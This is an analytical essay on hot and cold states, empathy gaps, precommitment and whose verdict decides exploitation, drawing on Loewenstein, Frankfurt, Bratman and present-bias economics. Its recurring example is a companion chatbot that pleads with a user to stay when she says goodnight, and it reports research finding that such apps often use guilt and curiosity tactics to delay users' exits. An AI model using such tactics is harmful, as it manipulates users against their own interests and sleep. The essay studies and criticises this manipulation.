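# Hot and cold states, precommitment, and whose verdict decides whether a person was exploited

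## The question and the terms it needs

People often approve of what they are doing while they do it and disapprove the next morning. Philosophers and economists have long studied such conflicts as problems of self-control and changing preferences. Artificial intelligence researchers have recently met them too, because chatbots and recommendation feeds act on what people want. These conflicts make it especially hard to judge whether an advertisement, an app or another person took advantage of someone. A natural test is whether the person would endorse the effect on reflection, but someone who approves at night and disapproves in the morning seems to give two answers.

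In an invented case, Ruth opens a companion app, a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. It is 23:00, and she means to stay twenty minutes. At 23:20 she types goodnight, and the chatbot replies with a plea to stay. She stays another ninety minutes, until 00:50. At 23:30 she is glad she didn't leave. At 08:00 she wishes she had gone to bed. A month later she mildly regrets staying.

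Ruth is fictional, but pleas like this are common. For the working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user and say goodbye to popular companion apps 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app replied with one of six tactics for delaying the exit, such as appealing to guilt or hinting that it had more to tell. In controlled chats with American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times.

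### The endorsement test

In this report, an input (a message, an advert, a design feature) is an exploit if it works through a weakness in the person's judgment and the person does not reflectively endorse it. Reflective endorsement is the person's approval after considering what happened and how it came about.

Suppose the first condition holds for Ruth, because the plea worked on her reluctance to walk out on something that sounded hurt. Whether the plea was an exploit then depends on her endorsement, and no one can apply the test without first deciding which of her judgments counts. The plea was not an exploit if her approval at 23:30 counts, but it was if her disapproval at 08:00 does. Her mild regret a month later could support either verdict, depending on how much regret amounts to withholding endorsement.

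Real statements of the test can leave this open. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, holds that acceptable reliance on the model is the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection", but it doesn't specify when the reflection should happen. The document leans towards the later Ruth, since it asks for weight on long-term flourishing and warns against technology that serves short-term interests to people's long-term detriment. It still doesn't settle whether the relevant reflection is the next morning's or the next month's.

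Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, do specify when to judge. They treat a person's preferences as a state θ that changes over time, and they judge a whole course of events τ from the state θ_T that the person has reached at the end, time T. A quantity D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is at that point, and it is high if she would then prefer some change to the events that was readily available. A system's conduct is admissible if D stays within a tolerance ε. The formula doesn't set T or ε, and the verdict can depend on both. Suppose the readily available change is that Ruth leaves at 23:20, and her dissatisfaction, in made-up scores out of ten, is 0 at 23:30, 7 at 08:00 and 2 after a month. With a tolerance of 3, the app passes if the episode ends at 23:30, fails if it ends at 08:00, and passes again if it ends a month later. With a tolerance of 1, it also fails if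 the episode ends a month later.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by the standards of every evaluative state the person could come to occupy. Ruth's evening is an example. Leaving at 23:20 is best by her 08:00 standards and staying is best by her 23:30 standards, so anyone who calls one of them the right outcome has already picked a standard. They add that the formal structure may not be enough to settle which standard to pick, because a different story with the same structure can reverse people's intuitions. If the chatbot were instead a frightened friend who asked Ruth to stay on the phone, she might approve at 23:30, curse the lost sleep at 08:00 and be mildly sorry a month later, but few people would say that the friend had exploited her.

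Asking what Ruth would think if she were fully informed helps when one of her verdicts rests on a mistake, such as a belief that the chatbot would suffer if she left. It doesn't help if she knows the same facts at both times and weighs them differently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the same problem for longer stretches of life: if a system aims at informed preferences instead of expressed ones, what should it do when the informed preferences themselves change?

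### States, time-slices and verdicts

A hot state is a condition such as craving, hunger, pain, anger, arousal or longing that strongly pulls attention and motivation towards one thing. In a cold state, no such pull is active. The classic account is the economist George Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996), which says that "visceral factors" like these narrow attention in specific ways. Hunger makes food more valuable relative to everything else, and food now more valuable relative to food later, but a hungry person probably chooses between money today and money next week much as anyone else does. Intense states also tend to make people more selfish. So if Ruth is in a hot state at 23:30, there is reason to question her judgment of the conversation and of the sleep she is giving up for it, but much less reason to question her views on her pension.

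People can act sensibly in a hot state and make mistakes in a cold one. Loewenstein gives the example of someone slightly sleepy who leaves work early to catch up on sleep, which is a reasonable choice. More intense states cause trouble, and at the extreme people no longer decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. Loewenstein told Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022) that people make their worst mistakes when cold, because they cannot imagine how they would behave when hot. The hot-cold empathy gap is the tendency, in one state, to mispredict or misunderstand what one wants or does in the other. Experimenters have measured it in several settings.

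A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment or over one short period. Ruth at 23:30 and Ruth at 08:00 are two time-slices of one woman. The term specifies when a person holds an attitude, and does not imply that she contains separate selves. Some economists have modelled self-control as a contest between a far-sighted self and a series of short-sighted ones. Loewenstein points out that this metaphor fails because the short-sighted selves never cooperate with each other. People put the alarm clock across the room to defeat tomorrow's sleepy self, but when they sleep in, they rarely disable the alarm to help the next morning's sleepy self do the same.

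A verdict is a person's approval or disapproval, at a particular time, of what an input led them to do, want or believe. It is an in-the-moment verdict if they give it in the hot state, during the event, and a calm verdict if they give it in a cold state, before or after the event.

A person's verdict can differ from their behaviour. Loewenstein quotes Adam Smith on the man who, at the height of passion, trembles at what he is about to do because he knows he is breaking a rule he made in his "cool hours". He acts one way while judging that he should act the other. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on a related point, that people have desires about their own desires. A calm verdict can also differ from a reflective one. Ruth could wake up calm, think "silly me", and never ask why she stayed. Reflective endorsement requires her to consider how the effect came about, which calm may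 make easier but doesn't guarantee.

With these terms one can set out the moments at which somebody might ask Ruth for a verdict.

| Moment | In Ruth's case | Probable state | Verdict on staying late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 23:00 | Cold, unless she is already lonely | Implicitly against: she plans twenty minutes |
| During | 23:30 | Hot | For |
| Just after | 00:50 | Longing fades, sleepiness grows | Unknown: nobody asks |
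| The next day | 08:00 | Tired, perhaps irritable | Against |
| Weeks later | A month on | Cold | Mildly against |

The state column is guesswork, which makes the test hard to apply. The 08:00 verdict may not be a cold one. Strong fatigue pulls attention towards sleep just as longing pulls it towards company, so an exhausted woman who condemns a late night may be giving a second hot verdict, opposite to the first. The 23:00 verdict, from before the event, has a different weakness, because Ruth had planned her bedtime but had probably formed no view about what to do if the chatbot pleaded with her.

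Some people who foresee the conflict use precommitment, which means restricting or penalising their own later choices. The standard example is the story of Ulysses and the sirens in Homer's *Odyssey*, which Standard Ebooks' *Book 12* gives in Bryant's verse translation. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the sirens' song draws sailors to their deaths. On her advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song and live. He orders them to bind him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he signals to be let go, but they add more rope and keep him bound until the ship is out of earshot.

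Ulysses told his crew in advance which of his verdicts to obey, whereas Ruth only intended to stop after twenty minutes. People drop intentions like that every day without anyone having wronged them. If she had set a timer to lock the app at 23:20, that would have been evidence of which verdict she wanted to govern.

### Prediction, welfare and authority

"Which verdict counts?" combines three questions. The question of prediction is which verdict best forecasts what the person will do. The question of welfare is which verdict best tracks what is good for her. The question of authority is which verdict should settle the matter, whether or not it is the wisest.

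A study of childbirth shows why prediction, welfare and authority are separate questions. Loewenstein recounts that Christensen-Szalanski asked expectant women to make a non-binding decision about anaesthesia, and a majority said they wanted to avoid it. Most of them reversed their decision once labour pain began. Women who had given birth before also reversed, so inexperience does not explain the change. The women's calm decisions were a poor guide to what they would ask for in labour, but the study does not establish which choice was better for them. Perhaps the women in labour had learned how much it was worth to avoid the pain, or perhaps the pain crowded out things they would go on caring about. A midwife who hears the request must also decide whether the earlier or the later decision has authority, and she would face that question even if she knew which choice would leave the patient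 happier.

Economists' vocabulary can blur the first two questions. Loewenstein separates the "actual value" of a good, which a person's behaviour implies, from its "desired value", which the person regards as being in their own interest. He proposes that the gap between them grows as the visceral factor intensifies. The distinction is useful, but desired value is still the person's own belief, and people can be wrong about their interests even when they are calm. Ruth's 08:00 view that the evening was a waste is evidence about her welfare, but so are her sleep, her loneliness and what she would otherwise have done with the ninety minutes.

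An app can also serve a user's welfare while overstepping its authority. In its document, Anthropic asks its models to attend to a user's long-term flourishing and to respect the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview. If going to bed at 23:20 would have been better for Ruth, an app that locked her out for that reason, without her having asked for it, would have served her welfare but arguably overstepped its authority. The app that pleaded with her left the choice formally hers, but the fact that she stayed isn't enough to show that the plea served her welfare.

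### Her choice and her regret

One of the two popular short answers to Ruth's case, that nobody exploited her because she chose to stay, fails because a successful exploit works by producing that choice. A confidence trickster's victim also chooses to hand over the money, so a test based on choice alone would clear every trickster who avoided force. Staying is not even good evidence that she enjoyed herself. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger at being held back explained the effect of the manipulative farewells, and found no such role for enjoyment. In a further experiment, the tactics that prolonged use also raised people's sense of being manipulated and their stated intention to quit. Ruth's case is harder because she does approve at 23:30, and her approval deserves some weight, though it is only one verdict among several.

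The other answer, that the app exploited her because she regretted it, would count too many things as exploitation. People regret parties, second helpings and novels that kept them up until two, and usually nobody has exploited them. Regret also depends on how things turn out. Ruth might have felt little of it if her morning meeting had been cancelled. Kanwal and Tran note that people may also later approve of actions that felt burdensome at the time, so a bad feeling at any single point proves little.

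Loewenstein also proposes that people forget how strongly a past state acted on them, so what they did under its influence later baffles them. He cites a survey by Morley in which 41% of respondents, asked to recall a painful event, had no memory of the sensation itself. He also cites Irena Scherbakowa, who interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror. People who had confessed or betrayed friends after being kept standing or awake seemed especially haunted years later, and Loewenstein suggests that they could no longer understand how such apparently mild methods had broken them. Their regret was real, but it rested on a misjudgment of the pressure they had been under. Ruth's regret after a month may rest in small part on the same error, if she has forgotten how lonely she was.

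Testing only for regret also clears too many influences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about health until she is content to eat badly. She ends up with no regrets, though her initial self would have been horrified. If lack of regret cleared an influence, an exploiter's surest defence would be to keep influencing the victim until the regret was gone.

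It therefore matters why two verdicts differ, as well as which came later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that when people's moral preferences shift between sessions, whether an AI system should follow the earlier preferences, the later ones or some combination depends on the reasons for the shift. If Ruth disapproves at 08:00 because she has since read that the app pleads with everyone who says goodnight, she has learned something relevant to how the effect came about. If she disapproves only because she is tired, she has changed state, and her verdict may change back at 23:00.

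## Testing whether the verdict depends on the person's state

Between 23:30 and 08:00, Ruth's loneliness faded, but she also grew tired from lost sleep, the conversation ended, and she had the night to work out something new about the app. Asking her once at each time can't show which of these changed her verdict. To show that her state was the cause, a test has to vary the state she is in when she judges independently of the state she is judging, and give her the same facts each time.

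A researcher could describe two evenings to Ruth, one on which she is lonely and one on which she is content. On both, the chatbot pleads with her at 23:20 and she stays another ninety minutes. The researcher would ask whether she approves of staying on each evening, asking her once when she is lonely and once when she is calm.

| | Verdict on the lonely evening | Verdict on the contented evening |
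|---|---|---|
| Ruth answers while lonely | Her state matches the evening | A hot judge, a cold situation |
| Ruth answers while calm | A cold judge, a hot situation | Her state matches the evening |

Ruth's answers can differ along a row without either being wrong. Company may be worth more to her when she is lonely, so she can sensibly approve of staying on one evening and disapprove on the other. A difference down a column means she gave two answers to the same question about the same evening. If she knew the same things both times, her state when she answered is the likely cause.

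Ruth might remember her first answer, or something might happen between the two sessions, so experimenters often randomly assign different people to the conditions. They can also ask the same person a third time, after the first state has returned. If Ruth gives her first answer again when she is calm, that suggests the change came from her state rather than from learning, since she should still know whatever she learned while lonely.

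### Why a state might change a judgment

Loewenstein distinguishes visceral factors from tastes. A taste, such as preferring jazz to opera, changes slowly and tends to stay changed. Visceral factors such as hunger and fear come and go within hours, feel good or bad in themselves, and don't lastingly change what the person is disposed to do. He gives three reasons to expect these states to distort judgment: they narrow attention, they shorten the time horizon, and people remember them poorly afterwards.

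Loewenstein attributes the shorter time horizon, which applies only to things that would relieve the state, to the craving itself and not to a general preference for having things at once. He draws on Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell to get a lesser treat immediately or wait for a better one. Waiting was harder when they could see either treat, but a photograph of the better treat helped them wait. If the children had simply overvalued immediate rewards, seeing the later treat should not have made waiting harder.

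Later evidence fits this claim poorly, which makes the shortened time horizon the least secure part of the theory. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a 2022 review, collects experiments on how steeply a reward loses value as the wait for it grows. Yi and Landes found that 28 smokers became more impatient for hypothetical money after 24 hours without smoking, but found no effect for hypothetical cigarettes or for money they might really receive. On Loewenstein's account, the effect should have been largest for cigarettes, although money can buy cigarettes. Field and colleagues found more impatience for both money and cigarettes among 30 smokers, while Ashare and McKee found no effect on choices about money among 58.

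People can usually remember that they were in pain, when it happened and what caused it, but they can't call up the sensation as they can a face or a tune. In Morley's survey, nobody reported feeling the pain again. Yet about half the studies that asked women to rate the pain of a past childbirth found accurate recall, and the rest found that the women underestimated it. People may lose the feeling of a state more than the facts about it. That could still make their forecasts wrong, if they judge how strongly a state will influence them by how strongly they can imagine its influence now.

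Loewenstein lists tentative propositions about the resulting errors, which vary in direction, time and person. In a cold-to-hot error, a calm person underestimates a hot state. In a hot-to-cold error, a person in a hot state fails to allow for cooling down. For example, someone ill on Monday cancels Friday's appointments and is well by Tuesday. Either error can concern the future or the past. People also make these errors about each other. A parent who is hot from carrying a baby finds it hard to believe that the baby isn't hot. An official who reads Ruth's chat log at a desk in the afternoon is also a cold judge of a hot situation, with even less to go on than Ruth has at 08:00.

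The forecasting error also has a formal statement. Let v(x, a, 0) be the value that a person will place on consuming x at the moment of consumption, when hunger stands at level a, and let v̂(x, a, 0) be their earlier forecast of that value. Now compare a meal x with a meal x\* that they will eat at a higher level of hunger a\*. Loewenstein's claim is:

if v̂(x\*, a\*, 0) = v̂(x, a, 0), then v(x\*, a\*, 0) > v(x, a, 0).

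In words, if the two meals look equally tempting in advance, the one eaten in greater hunger will turn out to be more tempting.

He distinguishes this from a second tendency, giving future states little weight when making plans, which has the opposite effect. Someone who cares little about tomorrow's sleepiness will happily put the alarm clock across the room, while someone who fails to foresee the sleepiness will see no reason to. Researchers can easily confuse the two tendencies if they record only what people choose in advance.

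### Choosing for a hungrier or a fuller self

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, collected data for all four cells of the table. They offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose either fruit or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps, to receive a week later at a stated time of day. Both the choice and the delivery were set for either straight after lunch, when people would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers varied the two times independently, with fifty people in each cell. The figures are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack.

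| | Snack to arrive when hungry | Snack to arrive when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose while full | 56% | 26% |

The 42% figure is 44% when calculated from the paper's own counts of people. Down the columns, choosing while hungry raised the share by 22 points for snacks due at a time when people would be hungry, and by 16 points for snacks due when they would be full. Everyone in a column chose from the same snacks for the same time of day, so the difference is most likely due to how hungry they were when they chose. Along the rows, people did allow for their future hunger, which changed the share by 36 points if they were hungry when choosing and by 30 points if they were full.

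Read and van Leeuwen report these row differences as the sizes of the two empathy gaps. This is confusing, because the row differences measure how far people adjusted, while the column differences measure the shortfall. Their conclusion that the gaps are about equal holds on either reading, because the effect of present hunger did not depend reliably on future hunger. This result is mildly surprising because Loewenstein had expected present states to have only a minor effect on plans for a time when the state would be gone.

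A week later, the researchers returned and, without warning, let people choose again. Based on the number who changed their minds, the share taking an unhealthy snack rose to about 92% and 88% in the two groups that were hungry at delivery. It rose to about 82% among people who had first chosen while hungry but were full at delivery, and to 70% among those who were full both times. The share in this last group had been 26%. Its members were presumably about as full as before, so a difference in hunger can't explain the 44-point rise.

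Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, can make a person's choice depend on when they make it. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate this with a choice between a virtue and a vice. Suppose fruit is worth 25 at once and 200 later, chocolate is worth 100 at once and 100 later, and a person halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. If they choose on the spot, fruit scores 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate scores 100 + 50 = 150, so they take the chocolate. If they choose a week ahead, everything is halved, so fruit scores 112.5 and chocolate scores 100, and they ask for fruit. They can know all of this about themselves and still choose differently on the two days.

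So the participants' preferences changed, and they may also have made an error of prediction. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Like Ulysses, such smokers make no error of prediction. They know exactly how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they ask their later selves to show a restraint that they won't practise now.

The authors may be too quick to attribute the whole 44 points to preference, because they never asked anyone what they expected to choose on the day. Some of the workers who were full when they ordered fruit may have believed they would want it. The columns don't resolve this doubt, since a full worker who orders fruit for a hungry afternoon might foresee that she'll want chocolate and prefer not to be given any. The columns do establish that the choice depended on the state in which people made it.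 To find out whether they also mispredicted, a researcher would have to ask both "What shall we bring you?" and "What will you want when we come?"

There is fairly good evidence that present hunger has some effect. In an experiment by Gilbert, Gill and Wilson, hungry people expected to be keener on spaghetti for breakfast than full people did. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, and people late in the afternoon are also tired and close to going home.

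### Predicting a craving

*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette et al., 2008) reports a cleaner test of prediction, using 98 smokers in three groups. One group predicted, while craving a cigarette, how they would feel in a second session when they would be craving again. Another group made the same prediction while not craving. A comparison group attended only a craving session, so the researchers could check whether making a prediction had itself changed what people later wanted.

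The researchers produced the craving by having people go twelve hours without smoking and then hold a lit cigarette, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*. They measured its strength by how much money a smoker wanted to wait five more minutes to smoke. Cancer Research UK's *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008) adds that a breath test checked for recent smoking, that the calm group held a roll of tape instead of a cigarette, and that both groups heard the same facts about the second session. A difference in information therefore can't easily explain why the calm smokers underpredicted how much they would value smoking while the craving smokers did not show the same shortfall.

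The researchers collected both a forecast and the later value, so this study can identify an error that the snack study could only suggest. The participants already knew craving well, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the error. But every forecast was about a craving session, so the study covers only one column of the table. Craving smokers might misjudge a calm afternoon just as badly. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* cites evidence that smokers in a craving state overestimate their desire for future cigarettes. The finding about calm smokers fits the wider pattern, but with 98 people across three groups, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

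### The same facts weighed differently

Ariely and Loewenstein's small study of sexual arousal, *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), separates state from information most sharply. They recruited 35 male students at Berkeley, who answered questions on a laptop at home, using a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). In the arousal sessions, the men masturbated while looking at erotic pictures, and the program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. The main comparison covers the 24 men who answered both aroused and unaroused, at least a day apart.

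Some questions tested what the men believed about the risks of sex, and others what they would do.

| Question | Unaroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use one even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
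| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says no? | 20 | 45 |

The men knew the risks equally well in both states, but they differed between states in how much those risks, and the other person's refusal, counted against having sex. More information would not have resolved this conflict between the two states.

Twelve of the men answered three times, first unaroused, then aroused, then unaroused again. Their third set of answers was statistically indistinguishable from their first, as expected if arousal had changed their answers temporarily and they had learned nothing lasting from it. But twelve people are too few to rule out a modest lasting change.

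Ariely and Loewenstein didn't observe behaviour, so their study can't show which answers better predicted it. They suspect the answers given while aroused did. Arousal may have made the men franker without changing what they wanted. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that answers to the most embarrassing questions should then have changed most, and they did not. This reply is reasonable but weak with so few men. In a footnote, they report that aroused men tended to be more short-sighted about hypothetical sums of money, which counts against the idea that a state makes people short-sighted only about what would relieve it.

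This experiment has the fullest record of follow-ups among the four. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated it with 91 men and women and added anger, amusement and neutral conditions, found that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original. People with more impulsive personalities reported riskier decisions. Crosby et al. (2021) cite two other studies in which aroused people reported weaker intentions to use condoms. They also describe an experiment by Skakoon-Sparling and colleagues that measured behavior rather than questionnaire answers, in which aroused men and women both took more risks at blackjack. It therefore seems reasonably well established that arousal weakens intentions to use condoms and increases risk-taking, and the effect isn't confined to men. The large differences in the table probably overstate it.

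### Explaining a state that has passed

Reflective endorsement is a judgment about a past choice. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2006) tested whether that judgment also depends on the person's state when they make it. Nordgren's doctoral thesis, *Thinking about Feeling* (2007), includes this work and describes the experiments in detail.

In the opening experiment, 78 Amsterdam students read the same story about a student who had studied less than planned. He blamed tiredness, while his parents blamed such things as lack of motivation. Before reading, some participants memorised nine-digit numbers for twenty minutes, some for ten, and some not at all. They then rated the possible causes from 1 to 7. The most tired group rated tiredness at 5.54, the moderately tired group at 4.82 and the rested group at 4.00. Ratings for discipline, motivation and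 willpower were lowest in the most tired group, at 3.56, and highest in the rested group, at 4.78.

The task may have affected people's judgments only by making them think about tiredness. Nordgren argues that this can't explain why twenty minutes had a stronger effect than ten, but a longer task could also be a stronger reminder. The follow-up with 148 students is better evidence against this explanation. The researchers asked some rested students to judge as if they were tired, which made them think about tiredness, and asked some tired students not to let their tiredness affect them. The difference remained, at 5.08 for the tired and 4.05 for the rested. So telling Ruth at 08:00 to imagine how lonely she was may not bring her judgment much closer to the one she made at 23:30.

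The third experiment tested how people explain their own behaviour. Forty students took a four-minute memory test with one arm in ice water at about 5 °C, while others took it with an arm in water at room temperature. The cold lowered scores, which averaged 5.54 digits against 6.40. Ten minutes later the researchers told all forty, falsely, that they had done badly, and asked them why. Half of them answered with an arm back in the ice water and rated the cold's influence at 5.40. The other half answered in comfort. Although they had felt the same pain only ten minutes earlier, they rated the cold's influence lower, at 4.42, and blamed their own qualities more, at 4.53 against 3.81.

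The comfortable group were also less satisfied with how they had done (3.05 against 3.75), although the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. People who blamed the cold more were more satisfied, and this correlation was clearer than the difference between the groups.

The experiments support the claim that a person's explanation of a past act changes with their present state. This result appeared in three related studies from a single research group, the last with only twenty people in each condition. The studies don't establish how much blame the cold deserved. The feedback was invented, so there was no true failure to explain, and the people in pain may have blamed the water too much. The story about the tired student has no correct answer either.

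### When the calm verdict is misinformed

People in the experiments made errors in both calm and hot states, so the results do not support the common view that the calm verdict is clear-sighted and the hot one distorted. Full workers ordered too little junk food for a hungry afternoon, judging by what hungry people ordered for themselves. Calm smokers misjudged their own craving, and students in comfort gave less weight to a pain that had measurably lowered their scores. In the other direction, hungry workers ordered too much junk food for a time when they would be full. The same pattern appears in the women whose preferences about anaesthesia reversed in labour and the heroin users who price a future dose according to today's craving.

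When Ruth's two verdicts conflict, either could rest on a mistake about the other state. At 23:30 she may misjudge how she will feel in the morning, and at 08:00 she may underestimate how strongly the plea moved her when she was lonely.

The ice-water study suggests that Ruth's calm mistake could favor the app, even though calm people are harder on what they did in the heat of the moment. If she forgets the pull, she may blame her own weak will, conclude that she could have logged off whenever she liked, and leave the plea out of her explanation. She would then regret the evening but not blame the app. Someone who hears only that she disapproves will miss this, so it is worth asking her what she disapproves of and what she thinks kept her there.

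### Faults to look for in a test

Small samples are the most obvious fault in this research. A study with twenty people in each group can reliably detect only a large effect, and if researchers mostly publish clear results, the published effects will tend to be too big. That may be why the larger repeat of the arousal study found a smaller effect.

Hypothetical questions cause a different problem, since people may answer them according to how they would like to be. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning asked students whether they would mime in front of their class a week later for a little money. When the day came, far fewer were willing than had said they would be. Because the study compared predictions with real behaviour, it is convincing evidence that the students predicted badly. But it doesn't isolate fear as the cause, because the performance had also become immediate. Asking another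 group on the day of the performance, before they became nervous, would have helped to separate the effects of fear and immediacy.

Many studies ask people in only one state. Lynch and Bonnie asked high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day whether they would still be smoking in five years. Only 15% expected to be, but 43% were. Either optimism or an empathy gap could explain this error, and researchers can't tell which did without asking similar students the same question during a craving. A companion app that asks users how they feel only during a chat has the same problem, as does a researcher who asks them only the next morning.

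## Which verdict has more authority: the arguments on each side

Suppose a careful test shows that Ruth approves of staying whenever she is lonely and disapproves whenever she is calm, although she has the same facts both times. Someone still has to decide which verdict settles whether the plea exploited her. Standard welfare economics doesn't have to face this question. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, trace its method to three premises: people are the best judges of their own well-being, a single coherent and stable set of preferences governs their judgments, and they choose what they judge to be best. If all three held, Ruth would have only one verdict. Her case casts doubt on the premise of a single stable set of preferences, so asking her may still be good advice, but it no longer settles whether she was exploited.

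Philosophers and economists have defended both verdicts. Some give a verdict authority because it is the better guide to the person's good, and others because it is more truly her own.

### The case for the calm verdict

The simplest argument starts from the way hot states narrow attention.

1. A verdict has more authority the more of the person's own concerns it takes into account.
2. A hot state crowds out concerns that have nothing to do with relieving it, and a calm one does not.
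3. Therefore the calm verdict has more authority.

At 23:30 Ruth is thinking about the conversation, while at 08:00 she can also consider her sleep, her job and the friend she will be too tired to see that evening. But calm people in the experiments on the empathy gap tended to underestimate the hot state itself, so at breakfast Ruth may think of all this and still give far too little weight to her loneliness.

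The argument works best where someone can name a concern the person stopped considering. Ruth's chat log might help with this check. If she wrote that she had a meeting at nine but that this mattered more, she hadn't forgotten the meeting. She gave it less weight than she would at breakfast, but that doesn't show she overlooked anything.

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a different kind of support. He holds that people decide in advance what they will do so that they can coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Plans would be useless if people reconsidered them whenever they were tempted.

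1. People govern their lives through plans and policies that last.
2. A verdict that recurs and fits those plans represents the person better than a passing one.
3. Calm verdicts usually recur and fit the person's plans.
4. Therefore the calm verdict has more authority.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman adds a condition for keeping to a plan under temptation. The person considers whether, once the episode is over, she would be glad to have kept the plan and would regret having dropped it. If so, she has a reason to keep it, even if she would now rather not. Ruth's plan to stay twenty minutes meets this condition at 08:00, but less clearly a month later.

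The condition gives the final say to a later, calmer view, which is what the defender of the 23:30 verdict disputes. Bratman can answer that anyone who makes plans already cares how things will look at the end of them. That is convincing for someone training for a marathon, but less so for someone who only had a rough bedtime in mind. Hot verdicts can also recur. If Ruth is lonely every night, she will want to stay as regularly as she regrets staying.

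### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) bases authority on how a person's desires relate to each other. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt is most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take it. She has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

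Frankfurt compares three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted, and if his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. He can't help wanting the drug, but Frankfurt still holds him responsible for taking it, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

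A defender of the calm verdict can use this as follows.

1. A desire is more truly a person's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her.
2. People want their calm desires to move them, and not their hot ones.
3. Therefore the calm verdict is more truly theirs and has more authority.

The second premise is true of the unwilling addict but not the willing one, and Ruth could resemble either. If she types "I really should go, I don't know why I can't" and wishes she could close the app, she resembles the unwilling addict, because her longing is moving her against a verdict she holds at that moment. If she is instead glad to be someone who stays up for a friend in distress, she resembles the willing addict. Frankfurt's theory then gives no reason to rank her morning verdict above her evening one, since people have second-order volitions when they are hot as well as when they are calm.

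The first premise also faces a well-known objection. Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires, so it isn't obvious why they should have any special authority. If a second-order desire needs the backing of a third-order one, the series never ends. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself decisively to a desire, which leaves no further question about higher orders. This explains how the series might stop, but not why the desire it stops at deserves deference. At 08:00 Ruth may wish that her loneliness had never moved her, simply because she is ashamed of being lonely, and she might not want that shame to govern her either.

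### The economists' long-run criterion

Economists have a more exact argument for the calm verdict, and it begins with a formula for present bias. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, write it as:

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

Here u_t is the pleasure or pain the person feels in period t, and U_t is the total value she places, at time t, on everything from then on. The long-run discount factor δ, usually close to 1, makes each further period count slightly less. The present-bias factor β reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion, however far away it is. If β equals 1, there is no present bias. Ericson and Laibson cite an estimate from households' saving and credit-card borrowing that put β at 0.51 and δ at 0.99.

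Suppose staying gives Ruth a gain of 6 now and a loss of 8 tomorrow, in invented units, with δ = 1 and β = 0.6.

| Point of view | Calculation | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| That evening | 6 − 0.6 × 8 | +1.2 |
| A day ahead | 0.6 × (6 − 8) | −1.2 |
| With the bias removed | 6 − 8 | −2 |

So Ruth plans on Monday to leave early on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she stays. The values +1.2 and −1.2 are the same size by coincidence. She reverses her plan whenever the gain from staying is smaller than the full loss but larger than β times the loss, which here means a gain between 4.8 and 8. With a gain of 6, she reverses only if β is below 0.75. If β were 0.8, staying would be worth 6 − 6.4 = −0.4 on Tuesday evening, and she would leave early.

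The long-run criterion sets β to 1 and therefore scores the evening at −2.

1. The preferences that persist are the right measure of a person's welfare.
2. On every day before the evening, Ruth ranks leaving above staying. She reverses the ranking only when the evening arrives.
3. Therefore the ranking without present bias is the right measure of her welfare, and it agrees with her calm verdict.

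Ericson and Laibson say persistence is the usual reason for adopting the criterion, but they list the choice of a welfare criterion among their field's open questions. One difficulty is that Ruth's extra weight on the present also persists, since she would make the same exception every evening. She prefers to leave on most days, which favors the calm verdict, but that doesn't explain why a majority of days should decide.

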